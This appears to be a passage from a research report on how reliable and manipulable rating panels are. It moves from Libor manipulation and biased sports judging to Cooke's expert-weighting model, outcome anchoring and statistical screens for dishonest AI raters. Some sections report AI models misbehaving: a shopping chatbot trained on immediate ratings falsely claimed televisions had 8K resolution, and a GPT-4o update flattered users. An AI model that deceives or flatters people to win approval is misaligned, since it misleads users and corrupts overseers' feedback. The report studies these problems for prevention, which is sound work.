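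From the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 to the end of that year, Libor was at least 22 basis points too low on average. That is about ten times as far as three banks working together could typically have moved it after July 2007. The wish to look safe accounted for roughly 20 basis points of a typical bank's misreporting in those months, while contracts accounted for less than six basis points at most banks.

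The assumption of equal borrowing costs is strong in a banking crisis. When Bonaldi replaced it with outside measures of borrowing costs, the wish to look safe was still the main motive, but this version couldn't estimate the size of the error in Libor.

Dropping the extreme quotes gives no protection if all 16 banks quote 20 basis points too low, because the middle eight are then 20 basis points too low as well. The rule may even have discarded some of the more accurate quotes. Barclays pointed out that its quotes were often in the top quarter and so didn't count towards Libor. Hou and Skeie note that a quote can be higher than those of other banks and still be lower than the bank's true cost. But Barclays's quotes would have been more accurate than its rivals' if it was understating its costs by less than they were.

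Libor had worked tolerably well before the crisis. Bonaldi found an average gap of only 0.6 basis points for the two years before September 2007. *Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in Libor Submissions* (2019) suggests that, in calm times, a bank's quote helped lenders find it. A bank that quoted too low received fewer offers, and one that quoted too high attracted offers that were too expensive to accept. Banks therefore had reason to quote honestly until investors began to worry about which bank would fail next. The panel's good record in calm years was poor evidence of how it would behave under pressure.

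### What investigators proved

Investigators proved the manipulation mainly with employees' messages. Bank quotes varied so much from day to day that investigators could rarely identify the false ones from the numbers alone.

Hou and Skeie describe the US derivatives regulator's findings that Barclays traders asked the staff who submitted the bank's Libor quotes for higher or lower figures, and that managers told those staff to keep quotes low to protect the bank's reputation. The British regulator counted at least 173 requests about US dollar Libor at Barclays between January 2005 and May 2009. *Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in Libor Submissions* calculates that this was about 1% of the bank's dollar quotes in that period.

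That percentage understates how common the practice was for the loan lengths that most contracts used. Banks quoted for 15 lengths of loan, but the messages concerned longer ones, such as one, three and six months. The requests equal about 5% of the quotes for those three lengths. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) reports that the British regulator found more than 1,000 improper submissions that the Swiss bank UBS had made on its own. Other cases involved several banks working together.

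Attempts to move Libor did not always succeed. The messages go back to 2005, but Bonaldi estimates that there was hardly any distortion in the final rate that year. Traders at different banks often wanted the rate to move in opposite directions, and even a successful request might move it by less than a basis point.

By August 2017, nine banks had agreed to pay almost $9 billion in penalties, according to *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*. Deutsche Bank paid $3.5 billion, UBS $1.5 billion and Barclays $0.5 billion. The chief executive of Barclays resigned in July 2012, days after the bank settled.

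Personal guilt was harder to establish, partly because the question left much room for judgement. Coulter and colleagues mention a trader who was sentenced to 11 years in prison. The UK Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2025 because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a quote influenced by trading interests could not be an honest answer.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2008 that the rates banks quoted for Libor seemed too low. In June, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the Bank of England proposals that included removing the incentives to misreport, but the method of calculating Libor did not change until 2013.

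### What the reforms fixed

From April 2013, the administrator waited three months before publishing individual banks' quotes. Investors could no longer use a bank's latest quote to judge whether it was in trouble, so banks had less reason to quote low. Researchers could still study the quotes later. Banks still had a reason to try to move the published average, because they held contracts that depended on it.

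By January 2014, the administrator had also cut the number of Libor rates from 150 (ten currencies and 15 loan lengths) to 35 (five currencies and seven loan lengths). This removed many rates for which banks had made few real loans.

Regulators also wanted banks to base their quotes on real transactions. Submitting a false quote costs a bank nothing, but to back it with a transaction, the bank would have to borrow at a bad rate or compensate whoever lends at one. Investigators can also check transactions more easily than quotes.

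This works best when there are many transactions. If a rate is the average of 400 loans and a bank arranges one of them at eight basis points too high, the average rises by 0.02 basis points. If there are only four loans, it rises by two. If there are none, an average can't be calculated. Even in US dollars, there were days in 2012 when banks made no one-month loans to each other, or no six-month ones, according to earlier research that Coulter and colleagues cite. The reformed Libor therefore still let banks submit estimates when they had no better information. Days without loans are most likely in a crisis, when banks have the most reason to hide their borrowing costs.

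Coulter and colleagues propose a way to get honest estimates even then:

1. The administrator asks each bank the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others.
2. It then draws a threshold rate at random.
3. If a bank's stated rate is below the threshold, the bank may have to make the loan.

Suppose a bank needs at least 3% to lend safely to a rival, and any loan it has to make pays the threshold rate. If it says 2.5% and the threshold is 2.7%, it may have to lend at a loss. If it says 3.5% and the threshold is 3.2%, it misses a profitable loan. Its best answer is therefore 3%. In normal times, the administrator would use these answers to identify suspicious transactions and fine the banks responsible. When there were too few transactions, it could calculate Libor from the answers themselves. Coulter and colleagues accept that banks could still collude.

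University of Amsterdam economists argue in *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) that whole groups of banks could have coordinated their quotes, and that both rates remained vulnerable after the reforms.

Regulators eventually abandoned Libor instead of repairing it further. Most of its rates stopped at the end of 2021, and the main US dollar ones in June 2023. Many dollar contracts now use SOFR, a rate calculated from a large volume of real overnight loans backed by US government bonds. SOFR is much harder to manipulate, and the shortage of three-month loans between banks does not affect it because it does not measure their price. But because its loans are overnight and have good collateral, it reflects little of the risk that a bank will fail within three months, which Libor was supposed to capture.

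### Judges who favour their own country

Sports judges' contracts rarely depend on the scores they give, but many judges favour athletes from their own country. Researchers can measure this bias because the judge's country is public and other judges score the same performance.

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) covers 29,383 scores that 55 judges gave to 5,305 runs in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks and each judge gives a score from 0 to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and all five scores counted. From that season, there were usually six judges, and organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores.

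The researchers compared each judge's score with the rest of the panel's scores for the same run, adjusting for how strict the judge was that season. Judges gave skiers from their own country an extra 0.37 points before the change and 0.13 points after it, though the later figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

Krumer and colleagues conclude that dropping extreme scores made the judges themselves fairer, but the evidence is only suggestive. The estimated bias fell by 0.24 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.09, so the bias may not have changed at all. It fell clearly in men's finals, from 0.64 to 0.11 points, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.48 to 0.47.

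Other things changed at about the same time. The researchers calculate that the larger panel could explain a reduction of up to 20% in the measured bias, which actually fell by 66%. From the 2019/20 season, software also warned the head judge about unusually large gaps between scores, which could have restrained biased judges even without trimming.

If trimming did work, a likely reason is that judges cared about their reputations. The published results show each judge's scores and strike out the ones that didn't count, so everyone can see whose score was extreme. A judge who cared only about helping a compatriot would still give the highest score possible. The organisers would drop it, but a colleague's high score that would otherwise have been dropped would then count towards the average, as with Libor.

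An extra 0.37 points from one of five judges raises the average by 0.07, which rarely matters unless results are close. *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (University of Amsterdam, 2022) reports a study of juries awarding style points in which a bias of at least 0.3 points could change almost 20% of final rankings.

To compare sports, Krumer and colleagues divide judges' bias towards compatriots by the normal spread of judges' scores for one performance. The bias was 16% of that spread in men's freeski before the change (29% in finals), 24% in dressage and 47% in figure skating. They also quote the economist Eric Zitzewitz's observation that "biases are larger where scoring is more subjective". Heiniger and Mercier found that gymnastics judges favour compatriots too. They also helped the sport's international federation develop a monitoring system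 that compares each judge's error with the error normally expected on that apparatus.

### Vote trading and hidden names

A judge's bias does less harm if the rest of the panel offsets it. In ski jumping, when a judge gave a higher mark to an athlete from their own country, the other judges tended to give that athlete a lower one. In figure skating, judges instead appeared to trade votes and score in blocs.

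The two sports also had different ways of choosing judges. In ski jumping, a central body chose them, and biased judges were less likely to judge at the Olympics. In figure skating, national federations chose them. A federation that wants medals has little reason to send the fairest judge, and biased judges were more likely to go.

Both sports limited the influence of extreme scores, which may have encouraged deals in figure skating. A judge whose inflated score is likely to have no effect on its own gains more from finding partners. A trimmed average can therefore restrain individuals while giving them a reason to collude, as the difference between four and five Libor banks also suggests.

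The best-known case is the pairs figure skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Five of the nine judges put a Russian pair first and four preferred a Canadian pair, so one different vote would have reversed the result. The French judge said that her federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for help in another event, but she later retracted the claim. Officials suspended her and awarded the Canadians gold alongside the Russians.

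The International Skating Union responded by hiding which judge had given which score. The reasoning was that a judge who sold a vote couldn't prove to the buyer that they had delivered it, so buyers should lose interest. Pressure from a judge's own federation should weaken for the same reason. But journalists, researchers and fans could no longer see who had favoured whom either.

Researchers still knew who sat on each panel, so they could test whether skaters did better when one of the judges came from their country. Zitzewitz found that this advantage grew slightly after the reform. His measure combines ordinary favouritism with vote trading, and he couldn't separate the two without knowing which judge gave which score. The union also replaced its whole scoring system in those years, so secrecy may not have caused the growth. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that hiding judges'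 names would be enough to prevent biased judging. The union restored the names in 2016.

The three-month delay in publishing Libor quotes was a better compromise for Libor, because the quotes needed to be secret only while investors might react to them. A delay would do less to prevent a deal between two judges, because either could wait three months to find out whether the other had kept a promise.

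### Does the comparison hold for AI panels?

AI panels are no larger than these, and their raters have at least as much discretion. "Which answer is better?" is no more precise than Libor's question about a loan of reasonable size. Trimmed averages are also calculated the same way in both settings.

Few AI raters gain anything when a particular model wins, whereas a Libor bank gained from its own false quote. The developer does gain, and it often chooses the raters or hires the company that chooses them. The skating federations are therefore a closer parallel than the banks, because they could influence results by choosing the judges as well as by pressuring them. Libor's worst years are still relevant to panels whose raters all work for one employer. If they all know which verdict the employer wants, they share a reason to lean the same way, and neither a median nor a trimmed mean would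 remove the effect.

Bias is also harder to find in AI ratings. Researchers can use a sports judge's nationality to decide which scores to examine, and the freeski study had 1,289 scores that judges gave compatriots in the years before trimming. An AI rater's interests, such as a second job with a competitor, are rarely public. The Libor banks answered the same questions every working day for years, while AI raters come and go and seldom judge the same item twice. Outsiders usually can't see the verdicts, let alone which rater gave each one.

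US law prohibited false reports like those Barclays made, and regulators could obtain the bank's internal messages. An AI rater who deliberately picks the worse answer, by contrast, mainly risks losing the work, and the employer that would investigate may itself have a stake in the result.

The lack of a proven case of capture in AI rating is weak evidence that none has occurred. Libor manipulation went unproven for years even though anyone could look up every bank's daily quote, and investigators proved it only by reading private messages. AI ratings have had far less outside scrutiny than those quotes.

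## Does checking raters against observed outcomes make them more reliable?

Regulators tried to repair Libor by having banks base their quotes on real loans where possible. AI developers can similarly use later outcomes to test, weight or replace raters' judgements, an approach called outcome anchoring.

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that helps customers with faulty routers. Three raters judge whether each answer will fix the fault, and a week later the company can see which customers got in touch again about the same fault. It can use those records to drop raters who are usually wrong, to give more weight to raters who are right more often, or to replace the ratings altogether and reward the assistant whenever a fault stays fixed.

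These uses bear on validity more than on reliability, because the customer records can expose a mistake that all three raters share.

Testing raters takes many outcomes. If one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the weaker one will score at least as well about 29% of the time on 20 outcomes and about 6% of the time on 100. Developers can collect gold questions more quickly, but only where they already know the answer.

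### How Cooke's model turns a record into a weight

The best-developed way to weight people by outcomes comes from risk analysis. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised it for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, and it goes by the name of the classical model. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the procedure:

1. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. One example is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe, asked a month before the World Health Organization publishes the figure.
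2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should therefore land in the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The analyst counts where the true values landed and works out a calibration score.
4. The analyst works out an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
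5. The product of the two scores sets each expert's weight. On the questions that matter, the analyst mixes the experts' probability distributions in those proportions.

For the calibration score, let M be the number of seed questions and s1 to s4 the shares of true values in each interval. The analyst first measures how far these shares are from the expected ones:

d = 2M × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)]

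The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a d at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score compares the expert's distribution with one that treats every value in the range as equally likely. If r1 to r4 are the shares of the range that each interval covers, then for one question

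information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r4)

and the analyst averages this over all the questions.

Suppose three people estimate what percentage of customers' faults the router assistant fixed after each of ten updates. The true figures were 25, 35, 42, 46, 48, 52, 54, 58, 66 and 75. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person gives the same three numbers every time.

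| | Low, middle, high | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Ben | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 96% |
| Cara | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Cara gets no weight because her calibration score is below the analyst's cut-off of 0.05. Her middle estimates were exactly as good as Ben's, but six of the ten true values fell outside her ranges, which should miss only one in ten. Ana's ranges were wide enough to be safe, but they gave the company almost no information. The model gives more weight to people who judge their own uncertainty well, and most experts are bad at this. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in earlier studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

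Ten seed questions are too few to distinguish finely between experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except for four middle values, which one of them got exactly right. The formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower half of the expert's range, so the more accurate expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. If their information scores were similar, the more accurate expert would get about half the other's weight. Hanea and Nane advise against treating such a gap as meaningful and recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical study.

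According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of an encyclopedia, if the cut-off is well chosen, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating their true beliefs. But an expert who cares more about the verdict than the score could answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then lie on the question that matters. Mixing the seed questions with the real ones makes this harder, provided that the experts can't tell which are which.

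### Does the weighting help on new questions?

Most evidence for the model comes from its own seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights.

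A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. Colson and Cooke found that, on this test, the performance-weighted panel was less well calibrated than the equally weighted one but gave much narrower ranges. It still scored higher on the product of the calibration and narrowness scores in 26 of the 33 studies. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much narrow ranges matter to the person using the estimates.

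The decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised this objection in 2008, when he found that weighting experts by performance had no clear advantage over equal weights on held-out questions. His method, which left out one question at a time, is also flawed. Dropping a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it, and the analyst then tests the weights on that same question. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts by other researchers to test the weights on held-out questions. True tests, in which the answers to the questions of interest later become known, are rare because people consult experts mainly when they can't get the data.

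A 2019 draft by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi helps to separate the effect of weighting experts by performance from the effect of asking them for ranges. Taking the middle of the experts' combined distributions, rather than averaging their middle estimates, reduced prediction error by 29% with equal weights and by 43% with performance weights. Equal weighting, which doesn't require knowing which experts are good, therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain.

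The method doesn't transfer easily to AI ratings. Raters usually choose between two answers rather than give a range, and Hanea and Nane say that a version for such choices has had little use and needs many more seed questions. They also accept that equal weights often do as well when the aim is a best estimate. Skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. So a rater's record on router faults would be weak grounds for giving them more weight on medical answers.

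### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Outcomes are most informative when people's judgements were confident and wrong. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up an earlier study in which expert reviewers rated research ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas written by people.

This time, 43 researchers each received one of the ideas at random, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas without changing the core method, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers from 1 to 10. Each paper received four or five reviews.

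| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and that difference is statistically significant. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four measures, but with 43 projects this gap could be due to chance. It appears significant on most measures only if the analyst treats all 181 reviews as independent.

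Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to see what had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, or that the experiments included no serious comparison. Some of the AI's ideas had also included large studies with native speakers or cultural experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Removing the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusions.

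On most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its second. For the AI's ideas, the two excitement scores were negatively related. A reward model trained on the first set of reviews would have learned to favour ideas that sound promising. The outcome was still partly a matter of judgement, because a second panel scored the finished work. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and newer systems may have better ideas, but neither limitation makes the first panel's forecasts more accurate.

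### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task and compared completion times, adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

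| Who estimated AI's effect | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. The estimate from the measurements was 119 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 102 to 139.

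Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they weren't poor judges of time in general. A company that tested them on those forecasts would have concluded that they were fairly good, and might then have trusted their judgement about AI too. Doing the work didn't correct them either, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. The study could compare the two methods because it used a coin toss to decide which one each task would use.

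The result applies to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) tried to update it with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept others away.

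In the new data, AI reduced completion times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes a small slowdown. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because people expected AI to help most with the missing tasks, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A forum analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up at 6% and showed that it could rise to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

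METR has since also gone back to asking users about gains in speed and value, but it warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately (METR, 2026).

### Letting raters see the consequences

Both studies suggest that people judge better once they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training. When raters score an answer immediately, the score depends on how well they expect things to turn out, and the answer can raise that expectation. Training on such scores can therefore teach a model to make people expect better outcomes than they will get.

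In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who must choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. With ordinary feedback, a simulated shopper rates the conversation when it ends. With hindsight feedback, the simulation continues, and the shopper rates the conversation only after deciding and learning whether the product meets their needs.

The measure of benefit to the shopper is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price that would have met the need divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but this benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions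 had it.

The language model Llama 3.1 produced all the training feedback. Two hundred people then tried the two finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Benefit to shopper | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

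A panel that rated the two chatbots immediately would have called it a draw.

Simulated outcomes can help even when they aren't accurate, because the simulator predicts what happens without seeing the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating can't improve the predicted outcome. Errors in the simulator can still mislead raters. If it wrongly assumed that ibuprofen never affects blood-pressure tablets, raters who saw its prediction would reward the reassuring answer, just as the original panel did. Shopping suits the method unusually well because the simulator only has to look up whether a product has a feature. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulator.

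### Rewards from tests and experiments

A developer that rewards a model for passing automated checks still depends on a person to specify what those checks should test. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, but it also accepts a correct proof of a badly stated theorem. Similarly, code that nobody would want to maintain can pass its tests.

METR (2026) measured the second problem. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Unlike human contributors, the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the result shows how far the tests overstate usefulness but not what the systems could eventually achieve.

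Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. Here human reviewers check the tests, which is the reverse of usual outcome anchoring.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposed research ideas, an AI system carried them out, and the results served as the model's reward. The average reward rose during training but the best result didn't, and the model converged on simple ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in one of the settings, the reward was the accuracy an idea achieved, or zero if the run failed.

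A rule like this favours simple ideas over ambitious ones. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and reaches 50% accuracy when it does, while an ambitious one runs 30% of the time and reaches 70%. If failed runs score zero, their average rewards are 0.48 and 0.21, so training pushes towards the simple one. The ambitious idea gets a lower reward because the system usually fails to build it, which is weak evidence about the quality of the idea.

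### Correcting AI judges with a few trusted results

Observing an outcome for every answer is usually too expensive, so several recent projects use a few observed outcomes to correct a cheap AI judge. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a judge scores each step of a task from 0 to 3. For each type of step, the method then calculates how often steps with each score led to success. If a 2 led to success about as often as a 3, the method raises the reward for a 2.

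Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a judge's scores to a small sample of trusted labels and used the corrected scores to compare five systems on 4,961 prompts. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Ranges calculated from the raw scores never contained the true value, while those calculated from the corrected scores contained it about 95% of the time. The method also tests whether the correction still holds for each new system, and it flagged one that they had designed to fool the judge. However, the trusted labels can themselves be experts' opinions, in which case the scores are corrected to match a better panel's judgments rather than observed outcomes.

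The check on each system matters because a judge that is slightly harder on one system can reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. Its figures fit a judge that approves 90% of the old version's good outputs, 87% of the new version's, and 5% of bad outputs from either:

old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%

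new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real gain of two points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point, and adding test items would only make the developer more confident in this wrong result.

Corrected judges can also supply rewards for training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusts an AI judge with about a hundred labels and reports that training on its scores made a model more accurate. The study's most useful feature is its comparison with a random reward and one taken from the answer key. Earlier work found that some models improve even with random rewards, so a rise in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the judge was any good.

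Checks against real users remain uncommon. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that used an AI judge, aligned with human raters, to vet short explanations of why it recommended a title. The team accepted that a good score wouldn't prove that the explanations helped anyone, so it ran a five-week trial on tens of millions of members. Sessions in which people found something to watch rose by 0.3%. But the trial compared explanations with no explanations, so it can't show whether aligning the judge with human raters contributed to the increase.

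### How selective outcomes reward the wrong rater

A company normally sees outcomes only for the options it chose. Suppose a coding assistant proposes 200 fixes, half of them good. A senior engineer lets 100 go live, and 90 of those are good. One careful rater correctly judges 85% of the good fixes and 85% of the bad ones. Another rater approves every fix without reading it.

| | All 200 fixes | The 100 that went live |
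|---|---|---|
| Good fixes | 100 | 90 |
| Bad fixes | 100 | 10 |
| Careful rater is right | 85% | 85% |
| Rater who approves everything is right | 50% | 90% |

When raters are judged by what went live, the one who does no work scores higher than the careful one. A standard rule for combining independent raters weights each by the log odds of being right. It would give the careful rater a weight of 1.7 and the careless rater 2.2, so the careless rater would win every disagreement between them.

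AI companies sell judges that predict which of two web page designs will attract more customers, and test them on published collections of past trials. Teams mostly build changes they expect to work and mostly publish the successes, so a judge that always picks the changed page would be right about 75% to 85% of the time on such collections, according to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026). The researchers fixed their hypotheses and predictions in advance to avoid fooling themselves. Most of their results were negative, and the test of their best result on new data was inconclusive.

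The remedy is to observe a random sample of the rejected options. In the example, the engineer could run ten of the 100 rejected fixes in a safe copy of the system and count each one ten times. On average, nine of the ten would be bad, which would bring the estimate for the careless rater back down to 50%. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, and the method should not be used where a bad option could hurt someone, such as sending patients dangerous advice about ibuprofen.

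Judgements are sometimes more reliable than observed outcomes. People can click only on the items that a recommendation system shows them, so click records favour whatever the system already promotes. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) compared how an AI judge and ordinary testing ranked recommendation systems. The judge's ranking was closer to the one from an unbiased test.

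The time allowed before checking outcomes also affects which outcomes are counted. If the router company waits a week, it misses faults that return after a month, so a rater who favours quick fixes will look better than one who favours lasting ones. Waiting longer makes the comparison fairer, but the company may have replaced the assistant by then.

### When users' approval was the outcome

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

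Before the release, OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably added to the problem. The company had not been testing for sycophancy before releases. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

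A thumbs-up is real user behaviour, but it is closer to the immediate ratings in the shopping experiment than to an observed outcome, because people press the button before they have acted on the advice. The users who press it are also self-selected. None of them had to cheat for this signal to go wrong, because training reinforces whatever earns approval. The trial then measured approval again, and a measure already used as a reward is a poor check on the model trained with it.

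A few experts were closer to the truth here than the aggregate data, but the case is weak evidence for trusting experts' hunches in general. The testers were worried about tone and style and hadn't named sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the trial results look good.

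### Choosing what counts as a good outcome

The choice of which outcome to measure can matter as much as the choice of raters. METR's trial measured how long tasks took, but some developers in the later study said the quality of their work also differed with and without AI. A streaming service that counts successful sessions is treating watching something as a better outcome than switching off.

Some questions can't be answered by measurement. If an assistant mentions prayer to someone whose father has died, a company could record whether that person comes back to talk again. But they might return because they found comfort or because they have nobody else, and even a perfect record of their mood wouldn't settle whether a company's product should raise religion with them. In Coyne's terms, outcomes can show which raters supply good evidence, but not who has the authority to decide.

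## Which statistical checks detect manipulation, and what do they miss?

When nobody can observe outcomes, a developer has to look for signs of dishonesty in the ratings themselves. Economists call a statistical test that does this a screen. A screen picks out ratings that deserve investigation, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because honest raters can produce suspicious patterns by luck or because they hold unusual opinions.

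Statistical checks detect careless raters more easily than manipulators, because a rater who doesn't read the answers shows signs of it throughout their work, whereas one who wants a particular system to win can rate honestly whenever that system isn't involved.

### Gold questions

A gold question has an answer that the developer fixed in advance. The developer mixes gold questions into the ordinary work and counts how many each rater gets right.

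Suppose every rater answers 20 gold questions with two options each, and the developer flags anyone who gets 12 or fewer right. The test flags 87% of people who guess and only 3% of careful raters who are right 80% of the time. But if careful raters greatly outnumber guessers, many of the people it flags will be careful raters.

| Share of raters who guess | Honest share of those who fail once | Honest share of those who fail a second test too |
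|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
| 1% | 79% | 12% |

A developer should therefore retest flagged raters on new questions before dismissing anyone. A longer test also helps. With 50 questions and a cut-off of 32, the developer would flag 98% of guessers and 0.6% of careful raters.

Raters who are careless or dishonest on only some items are harder to catch. Someone who reads half the items and guesses the rest would be right 65% of the time, and the 20-question test would flag them 40% of the time. A saboteur who picks the answer they think is worse on a random 5% of items would be right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest rater. Having an 80% chance of detecting that, with a 5% risk of flagging an honest rater, would take about 1,100 gold questions.

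A rater who cheats only for a favoured system can pass the gold questions as easily as an honest rater if none of them involves that system. To catch this, the developer would need gold questions in which the favoured system's answer is clearly worse. The developer also has to replace gold questions regularly, because raters can learn to recognise old ones.

For preferences, there is usually no correct answer, so developers compare a rater's choices with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who also studied how to pay raters, calculated how well this can work. In their model, a rater considers a share η of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. The rater then matches the expert this often:

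agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(e − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first answer and e is the chance that the expert does.

If careful raters and the expert each pick the more popular answer to an item 95% of the time, c is 0.81. A rater who considers every item then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who considers 80% of them agrees 82.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 190 checks. If opinion on every item divides 60–40, their agreement rates are 52.0% and 51.6%, and telling them apart takes about 170,000 checks.

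They also proved that any test of this kind has a minimum error, even if it uses the exact division of opinion on every item. On three of four real datasets, reducing the error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked items per rater. The fourth, in which most comparisons had a clear winner, needed far fewer. If a rater judges 1,000 items a week, an expert might have to recheck several hundred of them. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the rating instead.

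One recommended check is to show raters some items twice. If a careful rater contradicts themselves on 5% of repeats, about 110 repeats are enough to distinguish a rater who considers every item from one who considers only 80% of them, regardless of how the pool divides. Real raters may be less consistent than this, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. A manipulator who always favours the same system would also pass the check.

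### Agreement with the other raters

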